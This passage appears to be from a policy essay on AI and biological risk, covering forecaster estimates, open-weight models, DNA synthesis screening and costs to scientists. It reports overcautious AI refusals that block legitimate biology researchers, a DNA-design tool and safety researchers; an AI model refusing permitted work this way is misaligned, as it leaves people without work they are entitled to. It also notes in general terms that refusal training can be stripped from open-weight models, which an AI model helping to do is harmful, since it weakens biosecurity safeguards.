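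The exact figures deserve little weight. The experts gave a slightly higher risk if AI does well on a written test than if it enables half of non-experts to make a virus, although making a virus is much closer to an attack. OpenAI's o3 also met the written-test condition in April 2025 by matching the top team, which most respondents had not expected any model to do until after 2030.

The results of Active Site's laboratory trial made forecasters a little less worried about a large human-caused outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters before the results came out and 65 of them again afterwards. Their median estimate of the chance of such an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without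 it, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent. So forecasters think novices' skill matters, but they expect a fivefold gain in the laboratory to raise the overall risk by much less than fivefold.

The encouraging figure of 0.4 per cent depends on policies that did not exist at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that the law required the most capable models to be closed, so that nobody could download them. It also asked them to assume that companies protected those models well against misuse, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The estimate shows that experts believed strong safeguards could work, but it gives little information about the weaker ones now in place.

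### Models that nobody can recall

A developer cannot monitor, vet or cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. That person can also alter the model and undo the training that makes it refuse, as *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023) warned. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. If the lag is the same in biology, refusals and vetted access delay the spread of a given level of skill by only that long.

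Specialised design tools are even more open. Transformer reported that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between how easily a tool could be misused and whether it was open source. Developers do not seem to have held back the dangerous tools, and they cannot withdraw those they have already released.

One reply is that a delay of months is valuable if people use the time. Mythos Preview was restricted for that reason, but biological defences take longer to prepare than software repairs. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent of the model that Anthropic released in November 2026 would appear between March and June 2027. Attackers could then avoid the original model's safeguards months before the new American screening policy takes full effect in October, though the lag in biology may be longer or shorter than in hacking.

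Another reply is that some safeguards don't depend on controlling the model after its release. One is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that every copy of the model has the same gap in its knowledge. But every developer that releases a powerful open-weight model would have to do this, and some of the best developers are in China, where American and European rules don't apply. DNA screening doesn't need developers' cooperation, which is the strongest argument for treating access to materials as the main barrier.

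### The most lenient supplier

An attacker can get around screening by finding just one supplier willing to fill the order. If nine of ten suppliers screened carefully but attackers knew which one did not, the other nine would provide little protection. Market pressure makes this worse, because a supplier saves money by skipping the checks. In its policy, the White House acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with such firms.

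Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax.

Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and that nine in ten of those recognise a dangerous one. Screening would then stop 72 per cent of attackers who chose a supplier at random. This is less than the seven in eight needed to cancel the effect of AI in Righetti's model, but another independent safeguard could make up the difference by stopping a little over half of the remaining attackers. If attackers knew which suppliers were lax, screening could stop far fewer than 72 per cent of them.

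Reporting also makes screening stronger than a simple weakest-link argument implies. An attacker who tries a careful supplier by mistake may get a visit from the police before they can try a less careful one. This works only if suppliers report refused orders and someone investigates them.

### Costs to legitimate scientists

Almost everyone who asks an AI model about viruses or orders viral DNA has a good reason. Because attackers are so rare, even an accurate filter will block mostly innocent people. If one user in a million were malicious and a filter wrongly blocked one legitimate user in a thousand, it would block about a thousand legitimate users for every attacker it caught.

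Sørensen reports that Anthropic's limits on biological work have frustrated many researchers and hobbyists, and that the makers of SpliceCraft, a program for designing DNA experiments, can no longer use a leading model. Refusals also hinder safety researchers. They kept Cai and colleagues from measuring how well almost half of the models they tested could redesign a protein. Esvelt expects the American policy on screening to give universities' biosafety officers a great deal of extra work.

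Exemptions are the usual answer, and Anthropic provides them through its vetting of users and its Mythos programme. They work better for a large hospital or university than for an amateur, a small start-up or a scientist in a country the company does not serve. Vetting may therefore preserve most research while shutting out the people with the fewest alternatives.

The burden of DNA screening is easier to defend. Most people never order synthetic DNA, and for those who do, a check on an order interrupts their work far less than a model that refuses to discuss their field. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) says that many leading American companies already meet the standards in the Senate bill. Major suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole American market, which would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them. Monrad and colleagues also set a 2030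 target of cheap and easy access for legitimate customers.

Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals for a pandemic. This spending would reduce the number of people killed in each attack, whether by a novice or an expert, and would also help against natural outbreaks, but it would not reduce the number of capable attackers.
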